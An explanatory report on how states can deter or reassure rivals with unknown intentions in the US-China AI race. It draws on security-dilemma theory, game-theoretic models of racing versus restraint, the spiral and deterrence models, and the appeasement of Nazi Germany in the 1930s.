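# Reassurance and deterrence between AI rivals whose intentions are unknown

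## Why reassuring and deterring a rival pull in opposite directions

Deterrence and reassurance are the two main ways a state can deal with a rival it fears. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the rival expect to lose more from it than it would gain. Reassurance means convincing a rival that the state does not intend to harm or exploit it. Governments relied on both during the Cold War, and scholars now ask how they apply to artificial intelligence, mainly in the competition between the United States and China.

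Suppose one government watches another pour money into larger data centres and stronger models. A rival that was merely afraid of falling behind would do this, and so would a rival that hoped to dominate. If the rival is afraid, a slower programme or a believable guarantee may calm it, while threats will frighten it further. If it is ambitious, threats may stop it, while the slower programme gives it time to get ahead. The government has to settle on a policy without knowing which of the two it faces. (To say that a state "fears" or "wants" something is shorthand for what its leaders believe and prefer.)

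### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz (1950) named the underlying problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He described groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them, a condition scholars call anarchy. Each group worries about attack and acquires power to protect itself from the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. This can happen even if no group wants to conquer another.

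A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so that they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated it with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that could do so could also raid a neighbour's coast and cut off its colonies. British ministers recognised the threat a strong German fleet would pose to them, but often overlooked the threat their own fleet already posed to German trade. Bars on a house's windows don't create this problem, because they protect the house without threatening the neighbours.

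### Security-seeking and greedy states

In its pure form, the security dilemma involves only states that would be content with what they have, but some states are not content. A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has and prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a rival. A greedy state wants more than the status quo for reasons other than fear, and would exploit a rival that held back. The political scientist Charles Glaser made this distinction one of the foundations of his theory in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010). In formal models, a state's "type" is whether it is security-seeking or greedy, a fact hidden from its rivals.

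Greedy and insecure states call for different policies. Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor*, a Foreign Affairs article, that the usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by building up military advantages, communicating resolve and weakening it economically. The same measures feed the fear that drives an insecure state's behaviour. A government facing an insecure state has to keep its deterrent while persuading its rival that it wants only security.

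Glaser also warns in Foreign Affairs that many states are both greedy and insecure, and he thinks this is likely true of America's main rivals today. Restraint alone would tempt such a rival to take advantage, so a strong deterrent is needed, but the deterrent makes the rival less secure and perhaps harder to deter. Jervis adds that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors. Sorting rivals into two fixed types is therefore a simplification, but a useful one, because the right policy depends heavily on which motive is stronger.

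### Deterrence, reassurance, appeasement and restraint

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a national deterrence strategy for the United States. The government would commit in advance to responses such as sanctions if another state stole model weights (the trained parameters that make up an AI model) or attacked AI infrastructure. The public version of the policy would be deliberately vaguer than the classified one.

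Reassurance aims to change a rival's beliefs about the state offering it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses using mechanisms in AI hardware to guarantee that the AI programmes of a group of major states will not significantly change the balance of power among them. Scholars disagree about whether any such step can reveal a state's intentions. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, in the journal *International Security*, "offensive realists" hold that states cannot know one another's intentions, while "defensive realists" hold that a state can reveal its intentions by changing its military posture.

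Appeasement is giving a rival something it demands in the hope, reasonable or not, that this will satisfy it. For example, Washington would be appeasing Beijing if it lifted its export controls on advanced chips because Beijing demanded it, and hoped that Beijing would then ask for nothing more.

Restraint means choosing not to do something one could do. In AI, a state can decline to train a stronger model, or it can build the model and decline to use the advantage to subdue a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the word only for the second case, in which the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if its AI allowed it to "trample" them. A government might also show restraint for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as pausing a training run because it worried about its own safety testing. The pause would reassure other states only if they saw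 it and believed it was real.

Critics may object that any restraint is a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that its purpose is to benefit the United States by lowering the risk that a frightened rival starts a war. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning. Their answer holds if the rival is acting from fear, but the objection still largely applies if the rival is a greedy state.

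### Four outcomes

In this model, each of two states either holds back in AI or races. This gives four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for the value of each outcome to the first state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R: mutual restraint | S: the rival exploits the state |
| **State races** | T: the state exploits the rival | P: both race |

A security-seeking state most prefers mutual cooperation (R), then exploiting its rival (T), then mutual defection (P), and last being exploited (S). Jervis finds this ordering, R > T > P > S, in the "Stag Hunt", a story he takes from Rousseau. Hunters who stay at their posts share a stag, while a hunter who runs after a rabbit gets the rabbit and leaves the others with nothing. A greedy state prefers exploiting its rival to cooperating, so its ordering is T > R > P > S, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

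The two rankings differ only in their first two places, but that is enough to change behaviour. In a single round, the greedy state races whatever it expects its rival to do, because T beats R and P beats S. The security-seeking state does best by matching its rival, because R beats T if the rival holds back and P beats S if the rival races. Its decision therefore depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to hold back. Jervis notes that repeated play makes cooperation possible even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This helps less if a single round of AI competition could settle the contest.

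Planners can easily overlook R, the payoff when both sides hold back. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about extending a railway to Seistan, near the Persian frontier with Afghanistan, in competition with Russia. The writer compared the cases in which Britain alone built, Russia alone built and both built, and favoured building, but never mentioned that both might refrain. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which CBS News reported in September (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, 2026), covers only T and S, the outcomes in which one side gets ahead of the other.

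Jervis says the game becomes "Chicken" if a race is so dangerous that both states racing (P) is worse for a state than holding back while its rival races (S). A state that expects its rival to race then does better to give way, and each side gains by looking committed to racing. A race in which both states lost control of their AI would be a game of this kind if only P fell. But an uncontrollable system built by one state could harm the other too, so the same danger also lowers S, and it is not obvious which payoff falls further.

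### The two mistakes

A state that does not know its rival's type can make two mistakes. It can arm against a frightened rival and end up with mutual arming (P) when mutual restraint (R) was available. It can also hold back against an ambitious rival and end up as the only one restrained (S), when arming would at least have led to P.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three risks of the first mistake. The state that starts the race may lose it. The race may also lead to war, because it would speed up weapons automation, shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and raise fears that the balance of power was about to shift. Such a war could begin with a preventive attack, launched because a state expects its rival to be stronger later. Finally, competition may weaken safety work, and humans may lose control of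 the systems they are building. Rendall and colleagues are unsure about preventive war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to picture a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. They think leaders' calculations could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

The second mistake could be worse than the first, or do only limited harm, depending on how much advantage a lead in AI brings. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a feedback loop in which an early lead speeds up the next generation of AI and brings advantages in other technologies, perhaps enough to undermine existing deterrents. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write that if China were first to the brink of AI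 that improves itself, the United States would face an existential threat and might rationally threaten to sabotage Chinese data centres. Patell and Guest are more doubtful that a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position, because the holder would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which is technically very demanding.

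Washington had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme believed the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. He concludes that a state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign. How far a government can risk reassurance in AI therefore depends as much on S, the outcome if it is exploited, as on the rival's character. It can take the risk if exploitation would mean a few lost years in a commercial market, but if it would mean subjugation, even a small chance of facing a greedy rival weighs heavily.

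### Why AI makes the choice harder

According to Jervis, the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive postures look different from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, is no use for invading a neighbour. Chips and AI models are harder to classify, because a data centre that serves office workers can also train a system for cyberattack. Meserole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018) describes AI as an enabling technology that armies build into tanks, submarines and logistics, while commercial firms drive its development. Private ownership does not reassure a rival either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go program, as evidence of American state power.

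AI progress is also hard to observe. Rendall and colleagues write that AI, unlike planes and missiles, "escapes easy counting", and tests of what a model can do are often inaccurate. Two governments looking at the same evidence may disagree about who is ahead, and each may enter a confrontation expecting to win. Meserole distinguishes uncertainty about how a rival will use AI in battle from uncertainty about how powerful AI will become. In the 1930s the powers knew roughly what tanks and aircraft could do, but the way Germany combined them still came as a shock. With AI, the larger uncertainty is how powerful it will become, so a state that cannot tell what its rival intends also cannot tell how much it would lose by misjudging those intentions.

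A third difficulty is that each side describes its own work as protection. CBS News reported that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that hurried regulation would make America lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American. China's government has warned of losing control of AI, but it rejects calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS that Beijing regards such calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. A commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* (2026), argued that American restrictions will lead China to strengthen its capacity for "self-defense", and that Washington may then treat this as a new threat and add more restrictions. An observer can learn little about either side's intentions from these descriptions,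 because a greedy state would also call its programme defensive.

### How American and Chinese scholars apply the idea

Meserole treated the problem mainly as one of uncertainty, and his remedies follow from that. Full cooperation would make each country depend on technology from a state it distrusts. Full competition would break up the supply chain at great cost and remove the markets through which each side learns what the other can do. He preferred a mixture of the two, with fairly free trade in AI applications, strict controls on the hardware needed to produce them, and official channels for sharing information about the restricted technologies.

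In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies Herz's conditions to the AI rivalry between the United States and China. The setting is anarchic because no binding treaty governs AI. The two governments suspect each other and compete through measures they call protective, and the result has not made the world safer. Xiao accepts that Chinese industrial programmes such as "Made in China 2025" made American policymakers wary. But nearly all the security measures Xiao describes are American, including export controls and investment screening, and Beijing sees them as an attempt to contain China and preserve US hegemony. In Glaser's terms, Beijing is accusing the United States of being a greedy state. Xiao proposes starting with rebuilding basic trust, agreeing on "red lines" for national security and working together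 on AI safety.

Some American analysts make the same charge against China. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a US think tank, calls China's intentions revisionist and finds no substance in the 2026 US National Defense Strategy's claim that a "decent peace" acceptable to China is possible. Rendall and colleagues, who write from outside both countries, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so.

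Glaser's view of the wider US-China relationship explains part of this disagreement. He argues in Foreign Affairs that the security dilemma between the two countries should be mild, because the Pacific Ocean and secure nuclear forces protect both homelands. The dilemma is severe over Taiwan, and it is not a pure security dilemma there because the two sides disagree about the status quo. Beijing sees measures to defend the island as a threat to its territory. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced AI chips.

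American and Chinese scholars have found more common ground on narrower dangers. *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* (BOL News, 2026) describes proposals on military AI that a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua produced before an expected 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi. The experts warned that a defensive AI system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for a deliberate attack and retaliate before officials could learn what had happened. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for such incidents, and Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Neither government had formally adopted the recommendations.

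## Two accounts of how rivalry goes wrong: the spiral and failed deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two ways a government trying to keep the peace can cause a war, by making a rival's behaviour worse when it expected to improve it. In the spiral model, the government threatens a rival that was only frightened, and the rival becomes more hostile. In the deterrence model, the government makes concessions to an ambitious rival, and the rival demands more.

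### How each model works

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's chapter, describes how a spiral develops. One state punishes or threatens another. The other state, angry or afraid, widens its aims or becomes readier to fight for them. The first state decides that its punishment was too mild and adds more. Two countries with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way, so under this model the better policy is to conciliate.

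The handout gives three reasons why governments make this mistake. Leaders think well of their own conduct and believe circumstances forced it on them. They assume the rival knows this, so they mistake its anger for malice. Schoolbooks and speeches leave out the harm a country has done to others, so its citizens cannot see why anyone would fear it. Leaders also tend to expect a threatened state to give in, when it is more likely to resist.

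In the deterrence model, the trouble starts when a state makes a concession to a rival. The rival concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands, backed by new threats. When the first state finally decides to stand firm, the rival does not believe it, goes too far and sets off a war. The first state underestimated how much the rival wanted, and the rival overestimated how long the concessions would last. British policy at Munich in 1938 is the standard example. The model implies that states should refuse concessions from the start.

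### Why a hostile reply settles nothing

Suppose Washington tightens its controls on chip exports, and Beijing responds by restricting its own exports and spending more on AI. An official who believes in the spiral model would think Beijing is frightened and responding to a threat, and would recommend easing off. An official who believes in the deterrence model would think Beijing is ambitious and intended to do this anyway, or that it doubts American resolve because Washington has backed down before, and would recommend more pressure. Beijing's response fits both explanations. A calm response would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that the threat worked or that Beijing had planned nothing.

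Intelligence estimates often don't help determine whether a rival is ambitious. Schaub (2009) writes in *When Is Deterrence Necessary* that American planners in the Cold War inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet capabilities and worst-case scenarios. Reasoning from worst cases tends to make a rival look ambitious whether or not it is.

Jervis suggests, in a passage quoted in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki's study notes, that people debating policy should ask themselves in advance what behaviour by the adversary would count as evidence. The two models predict different responses to a limited concession. A frightened rival should relax some of its own measures because it has less to fear, while an ambitious rival should keep the concession and raise its demands. If nobody is threatening the rival, only an ambitious one would keep expanding.

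A government can run the test only by making the concession. The handout lists four questions that help to judge the risk beforehand. Does the rival have aims beyond those it declares? Are its claims legitimate, so that granting them sets no wide precedent? Is it so strong that it will attribute any concession to fear? Are the things it demands cumulative, meaning that they increase its power to take more? Advanced chips are risky on this last count, because a state that receives them can train stronger models. A prestige concession, such as letting the rival host a summit, is much less so.

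Some aggressors do not see themselves as aggressors. The handout gives the example of Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, which it says forgot each act of aggression as soon as it was over. Such a state sees resistance as an unprovoked attack, so concessions may be safer than firmness despite its record of aggression. Threats are safest against a rival that knows it is an aggressor and is testing whether anyone has noticed.

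### Glaser's refinement

Each model assumes one kind of rival. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, instead examines how a military policy changes an adversary's basic goals and its view of the defender's resolve. He argues that analysts who ignore these effects recommend the wrong forces and leave their own state less secure. The effects depend partly on the adversary's motives, which the table divides into greed and fear.

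| | Rival feels secure | Rival feels insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking rival** | Firmness is largely unnecessary | Firmness provokes (the spiral model) |
| **Greedy rival** | Firmness deters, concessions tempt (the deterrence model) | Firmness deters and provokes at once |

The bottom right-hand cell is the hard case, and Glaser later thought it likely to fit America's main rivals. Neither threats nor concessions work reliably there, and according to the handout, both may make the rival behave worse in some situations.

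A government can sometimes avoid both failures by judging a measure's effects on a rival's greed and fear separately. If the United States threatened to sabotage Chinese data centres, it would make exploiting a lead in AI riskier for Beijing, but also give Beijing a new reason to want one. Better protection against the theft of American model weights would frustrate a greedy China while doing little to frighten an insecure one. Few measures restrain greed with so little effect on fear, and a government that considers only whether a policy is "tough" will miss the difference between them.

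### Moves that reinforce and moves that offset

A spiral can occur without misperception. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fed by misperception, and treat the "tragic" spirals of security competition separately. Better information could clear up a misunderstanding but might not remove a well-founded fear. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* illustrates the tragic kind with a story from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A homeowner with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to.

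In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2012) built a game in which both of Jervis's patterns arise among players who reason correctly. Two players simultaneously choose to be hawkish or dovish. If both are dovish, each gets 0. A player who is hawkish against a dove gains µ, and a player who is dovish against a hawk loses d. Being hawkish also lowers a player's payoff by c, the player's type, which only that player knows. In this report's notation, R = 0, T = µ − c, P = −c and S = −d.

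A player who expects the rival to be hawkish with probability p gains this much by being hawkish instead of dovish:

µ − c + (d − µ)p

If the loss from being caught out by a hawk (d) is larger than the gain from exploiting a dove (µ), a higher p makes hawkish action more attractive. The players' moves then reinforce each other, and economists call them strategic complements. If d is smaller than µ, a higher p makes hawkish action less attractive. The moves then offset each other, and economists call them strategic substitutes. Two examples with c = 2 show the difference.

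**Moves reinforce each other (µ = 1, d = 3)**

| | Rival dovish | Rival hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| **Player dovish** | 0 | −3 |
| **Player hawkish** | −1 | −2 |

**Moves offset each other (µ = 3, d = 1)**

| | Rival dovish | Rival hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| **Player dovish** | 0 | −1 |
| **Player hawkish** | 1 | −2 |

The top game is a Stag Hunt and the bottom one is Chicken. In both, a player changes its choice when p, the chance it assigns to its rival being hawkish, passes one half. If a provocation raises p from 40% to 60%, a player who was going to be dovish becomes hawkish in the Stag Hunt, while a player who was going to be hawkish backs down in Chicken.

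Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist, who knows one player's type and can send a public message. When hawkishness on one side encourages it on the other, a hawkish extremist sends a provocative message only if that player is a waverer, who would be dovish if left alone but hawkish if afraid. The other player infers this from the message, expects a hawkish move and turns hawkish, and the waverer does the same. All types of both players would be better off without the extremist. Even the extremist's silence does harm, because the other player infers from it that its opponent is not one of the waverers who would have chosen peace.

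Where aggression by one side makes the other back down, a hawkish extremist has no influence, because a provocation would make his own side back down. A dovish extremist does have influence, because a campaign for unilateral disarmament can persuade its own country to give way, though it also makes the other country bolder.

Their example of a provocation is the December 2001 attack on India's parliament by militants whom Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Oddly, the model implies that such attacks are moderately good news about the other country's leaders, because an extremist has no need to provoke leaders who are already set on conflict.

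Baliga and Sjöström link reinforcing moves to the slide into the First World War and offsetting moves to the Second, when weak deterrence emboldened Hitler. Their results hold only when there is little uncertainty about which game is being played. They note that people disagreed on this point during the Cold War, when they debated whether toughness would make the Soviet Union retreat or become more aggressive.

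Baliga and Sjöström (2020) later found, in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, that one side's aggression encourages the other's if conflict does little harm and the advantage of moving first is large, and discourages it otherwise. In AI rivalry, a large prize for being first would favour a spiral, but the harm from open war between nuclear powers would work against one. Covert sabotage and faster spending would do the rivals much less harm, so a spiral seems more likely in those activities than in threats of war.

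### Which game is the AI race?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the question as a simple game. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one that neglects risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives B, the value of using a technology somebody else built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with a probability x below one half. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

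The answer depends on one comparison. Accelerating against a baseline rival adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected payoff and costs it c. If the gain is larger, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, the game is a Stag Hunt (Abraham and colleagues say "coordination game"), and mutual baseline is stable once both expect it. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2:

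| Shared cost | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag Hunt |

Mutual restraint is quite modest here. At baseline both countries are still building AGI, and one of them still gets it first.

In this model a country always does better to accelerate if its rival does, because the rival's decision has already imposed the shared cost on both and holding back saves nothing. The moves therefore reinforce each other whatever the payoffs, and a threat to race can never make the rival retreat. This result follows from the assumption that two reckless programmes are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues say future work could change. Suppose instead that the cost is 1 if one country accelerates and 4 if both do. The payoff when both accelerate (P) falls to 2, while the payoff from holding back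 alone (S) stays at 3, and the game becomes Chicken. Whether the AI race is a spiral or a game of Chicken thus depends partly on the technical question of how much a second unsafe programme adds to the danger of the first.

Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If they then choose one pace and keep to it, mutual baseline lasts only if its interim return beats the return from accelerating alone by more than

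((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

With the numbers in the first row of the table, that margin is about 0.1 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 4 when the chance is 80%. Countries can also agree to accelerate permanently if either one cheats. This threat works while AGI is distant but weakens as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish cheating.

Another RAND paper, Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repetition. It starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does best to sabotage the other. Root finds that the competition gets worse when he adds any of three things: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes.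 Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes growing shared dangers such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and the spread of the technology. Defection means sabotage in Root's paper and haste in Abraham and colleagues' paper, but in both a shared danger makes restraint possible.

Writers who think the AI race is winner-takes-all doubt that its dangers will restrain the rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe and race anyway. The article concludes that ignoring the risk of extinction is rational, because everyone bears that risk but only the winner gets the prize.

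That conclusion does not follow from the payoffs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher's post, models the winner-takes-all case. Winning with a controllable AI is worth W, losing is worth −W, and the winner loses control with probability q, a disaster worth −D to everyone. If nobody builds, the payoff is zero. Building while the rival holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D). Above that threshold, each side does better to hold back if the other does, and the race is a Stag Hunt. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

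The threshold does not depend on the cost of losing. Dreading defeat gives a state a strong reason to race if it expects its rival to race, but no reason to start a race that the rival would have stayed out of. Fear of losing does raise the amount of trust a state needs before it holds back. The Lowy article accurately describes what happens when that trust is missing, but wrongly presents it as a fixed feature of the technology.

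The post has two weaknesses. First, its threshold depends on how leaders weigh victory against catastrophe, and a leader who expected AI to end disease and ageing might put W very high. If victory would bring more than defeat would cost, both sides may prefer racing to a pause when q is low. Second, the post counts only the winner's AI as dangerous. Its author accepts in the comments that if the loser's AI could also cause the disaster, pausing would be the only stable outcome at high levels of risk.

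The size of the prize is also open to dispute. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to a finish line. If that is right, A and B are close together, and even a small shared danger would turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

All these models leave out the possibility that rivals see the risks differently, which matters a great deal when intentions are unknown. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and they list differing perceptions as a topic for further study. If Washington put the shared cost in their game at 3 and Beijing put it at 1, with the other numbers unchanged, Washington would match restraint with restraint, but Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did. Washington would then accelerate too, although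 by its own estimate each country would be better off if both stayed at baseline. Beijing would look and act like a greedy state merely because it thought the technology was safer. With such a rival, evidence about the dangers of AI might help more than threats or promises.

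## What the appeasement of the 1930s does and does not show

Most people who distrust concessions to an ambitious rival are thinking of 1935 to 1939, when Britain, usually with France, repeatedly gave way to Nazi Germany and went to war with it anyway. *What's the context?* (2013), a post on the British government's history blog, calls Munich a byword for failing to stand up to dictators. Scholars have been less sure of the lesson for decades. DiMuccio (1998), in *Review Essay*, complained that most journalists, politicians and even prominent students of international relations ignored the serious research on appeasement.

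### What each step gave away

On 18 June 1935 Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which allowed Germany a surface fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage and eventually as many submarines as Britain had. The Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace settlement, had banned German submarines. Britain handed over no ships, and German yards needed years to reach the limit. Germany mainly gained legal cover and a quarrel between Britain and France, which Britain had not consulted.

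On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that two treaties had closed to the German army. Britain and France protested and did nothing more. France lost its easiest way of helping its allies in eastern Europe, because German engineers could now fortify the border that a French army would have to cross.

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and then turned to Czechoslovakia, whose border region, the Sudetenland, had a German-speaking majority. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany three times that September. On the first visit, Hitler asked for the Sudetenland. On the second, Chamberlain brought British, French and Czechoslovak consent, but Hitler said this was no longer enough and demanded that his army occupy the area within days. The agreement that Britain, France, Italy and Germany reached at Munich on 29 September spread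 the occupation over ten days but otherwise changed little in Hitler's demands.

Most of Czechoslovakia's western fortifications stood in the Sudetenland. The country had called up about a million men in September 1938, and the Škoda works at Plzeň was one of the largest arms makers in Europe. Czechoslovakia kept the army and the factory after Munich, but the army no longer had a line it could hold. On 15 March 1939 German troops entered Prague without a fight. Hitler boasted to the German parliament in April that Germany had taken 469 tanks, more than 1,500 aircraft and over 2,000 artillery pieces. According to an International Churchill Society article (2015), three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France in 1940 had Czech tanks.

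Britain changed course on 31 March 1939, when Chamberlain promised to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain declared war two days later.

Britain and Germany were both rearming throughout, but Germany had started earlier. By common estimates, German military spending rose from about 8% of national income in 1935 to about 17% in 1938, while British spending rose from about 3% to about 8%. The gap in aircraft output narrowed at the end.

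| Aircraft built (approximate) | 1935 | 1938 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1,100 | 2,800 | 7,900 |
| Germany | 3,200 | 5,200 | 8,300 |

The year after Munich helped Germany on land. According to the International Churchill Society article, Germany had three armoured divisions in late summer 1938, all with light tanks that were already obsolete. A year later it had six, and the first medium tanks were arriving.

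### The popular lesson as an argument

The lesson people usually draw from these events rests on four claims:

1. Hitler was greedy.
2. British leaders could have known this.
3. Their concessions encouraged him.
4. Earlier firmness would have stopped him.

If all four hold, and if today's rival resembles Hitler, the deterrence model gives the right advice.

Hitler was clearly greedy. On 30 May 1938, four months before Munich, he declared in a secret directive to his armed forces that it was his "unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia by military action in the near future". Spartacus Educational's *The Munich Agreement* wrongly quotes these words as part of a speech. In November 1937 he had already told his senior commanders in private that Germany needed more territory in Europe and would have to take it by force.

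Because these statements were secret, it is harder to say what London could have known. Until March 1939, Hitler gave reasons for his public demands that a security-seeking Germany could also have given. He asked for equality in armaments, control of German soil and self-determination for German speakers, and many people in Britain thought Versailles had been unjust on all these points. None of those reasons applied to the seizure of Prague. But Chamberlain had already received one clear warning in September 1938. When he returned to Germany a week after his first visit, Hitler answered a concession with a larger demand, as an ambitious rival would, and Chamberlain still signed at Munich. The evidence was therefore ambiguous in 1935 and 1936 but much less so by the end of that month.

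It is also unclear how far the concessions encouraged Hitler. In August 1939 he reportedly told his generals that his enemies were "little worms" and that he had seen them at Munich, which suggests that the earlier concessions made him doubt the guarantee to Poland. But his directive of May 1938 shows that he had decided to attack Czechoslovakia before Chamberlain offered him anything. Treisman (2004) adds in *Rational Appeasement* that researchers have found only sketchy evidence that other governments judge a state irresolute when it declines to fight. The material effects are easier to establish. Germany had Czech tanks in 1940 because it had taken Czech territory in 1938 and 1939.

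"Firmness would have worked" can mean that a threat would have kept the peace, or that Britain and France would have done better in an earlier war. The Rhineland best supports the first claim, since the German force was small and the French army was much larger. By 1938 Hitler intended to use force, so a firm stand might well have brought war that autumn. The case for firmness then depends on 1938 being a better year to fight than 1939. The armour figures and the Czechoslovak army support that view, but British air defence was weak, with few fighter squadrons yet flying modern aircraft. Britain's one firm commitment, to Poland, failed to deter Germany. Defenders of the popular lesson reply that it failed because Britain had lost its credibility at Munich. That may be right, but Germany's pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 had also removed Hitler's fear of a war on two large fronts.

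The episode therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the popular one. Concessions are dangerous when they strengthen a greedy rival, and a government may not recognise such a rival until it has made several concessions.

### Did Britain appease to buy time?

A different defence of Chamberlain's government is that it was never deceived. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, distinguish three purposes of appeasement. A state may hope to avoid war for the foreseeable future by resolving a rival's grievances. It may want to settle with a lesser threat so that it can concentrate on a greater one. Or it may expect to fight the rival it is appeasing and want time to rearm or find allies. They argue that British policy was mainly meant to buy time. On their account, British leaders understood the Nazi menace and expected war eventually. These leaders believed that the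 balance of power had shifted in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis, and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

The aircraft figures fit this account well, as do some of Chamberlain's early actions. In 1934, as chancellor of the exchequer, he urged the Air Ministry to plan for the possibility that Germany would become a major threat within five years, and war did come in 1939. He also proposed spending less on imperial defence, even giving up the defence of the naval base at Singapore, to build an air force that could deter Hitler. Treisman concludes that Chamberlain had a fairly realistic view of the threat from the start, and that his eagerness to appease seems to have grown as the evidence of Hitler's ambitions mounted.

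Andrew Barros, Talbot Imlay and Evan Resnick replied to the thesis the following year, and Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) continued the debate in the same journal in *Correspondence*. Much of the evidence against the thesis concerns what British leaders said and spent. According to The National Archives' *The Munich Agreement*, Chamberlain came home "apparently convinced" that he had achieved peace for our time. *What's the context?* reports that he regretted the phrase immediately, so it is weak evidence of his real expectations. The spending record is stronger evidence, because a government buying time to rearm would be expected to spend more on weapons. A review in The New York Review of Books describes how Stanley Baldwin, Chamberlain's predecessor, rejected anything more than a token increase in military spending despite warnings about the pace of German rearmament.

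A third explanation is domestic politics. *When states appease* (2014), a study of Chamberlain's choices in the Review of International Studies, argues that he had strong electoral and party reasons to spend money at home, and that appeasement reconciled this with the demand for security. This explanation and the buying-time account can both be true. A leader may see the danger clearly, prefer not to pay for the full response, and hope that a settlement will make it unnecessary. Ministers also differed in their views, and Chamberlain probably both hoped for peace and prepared for war.

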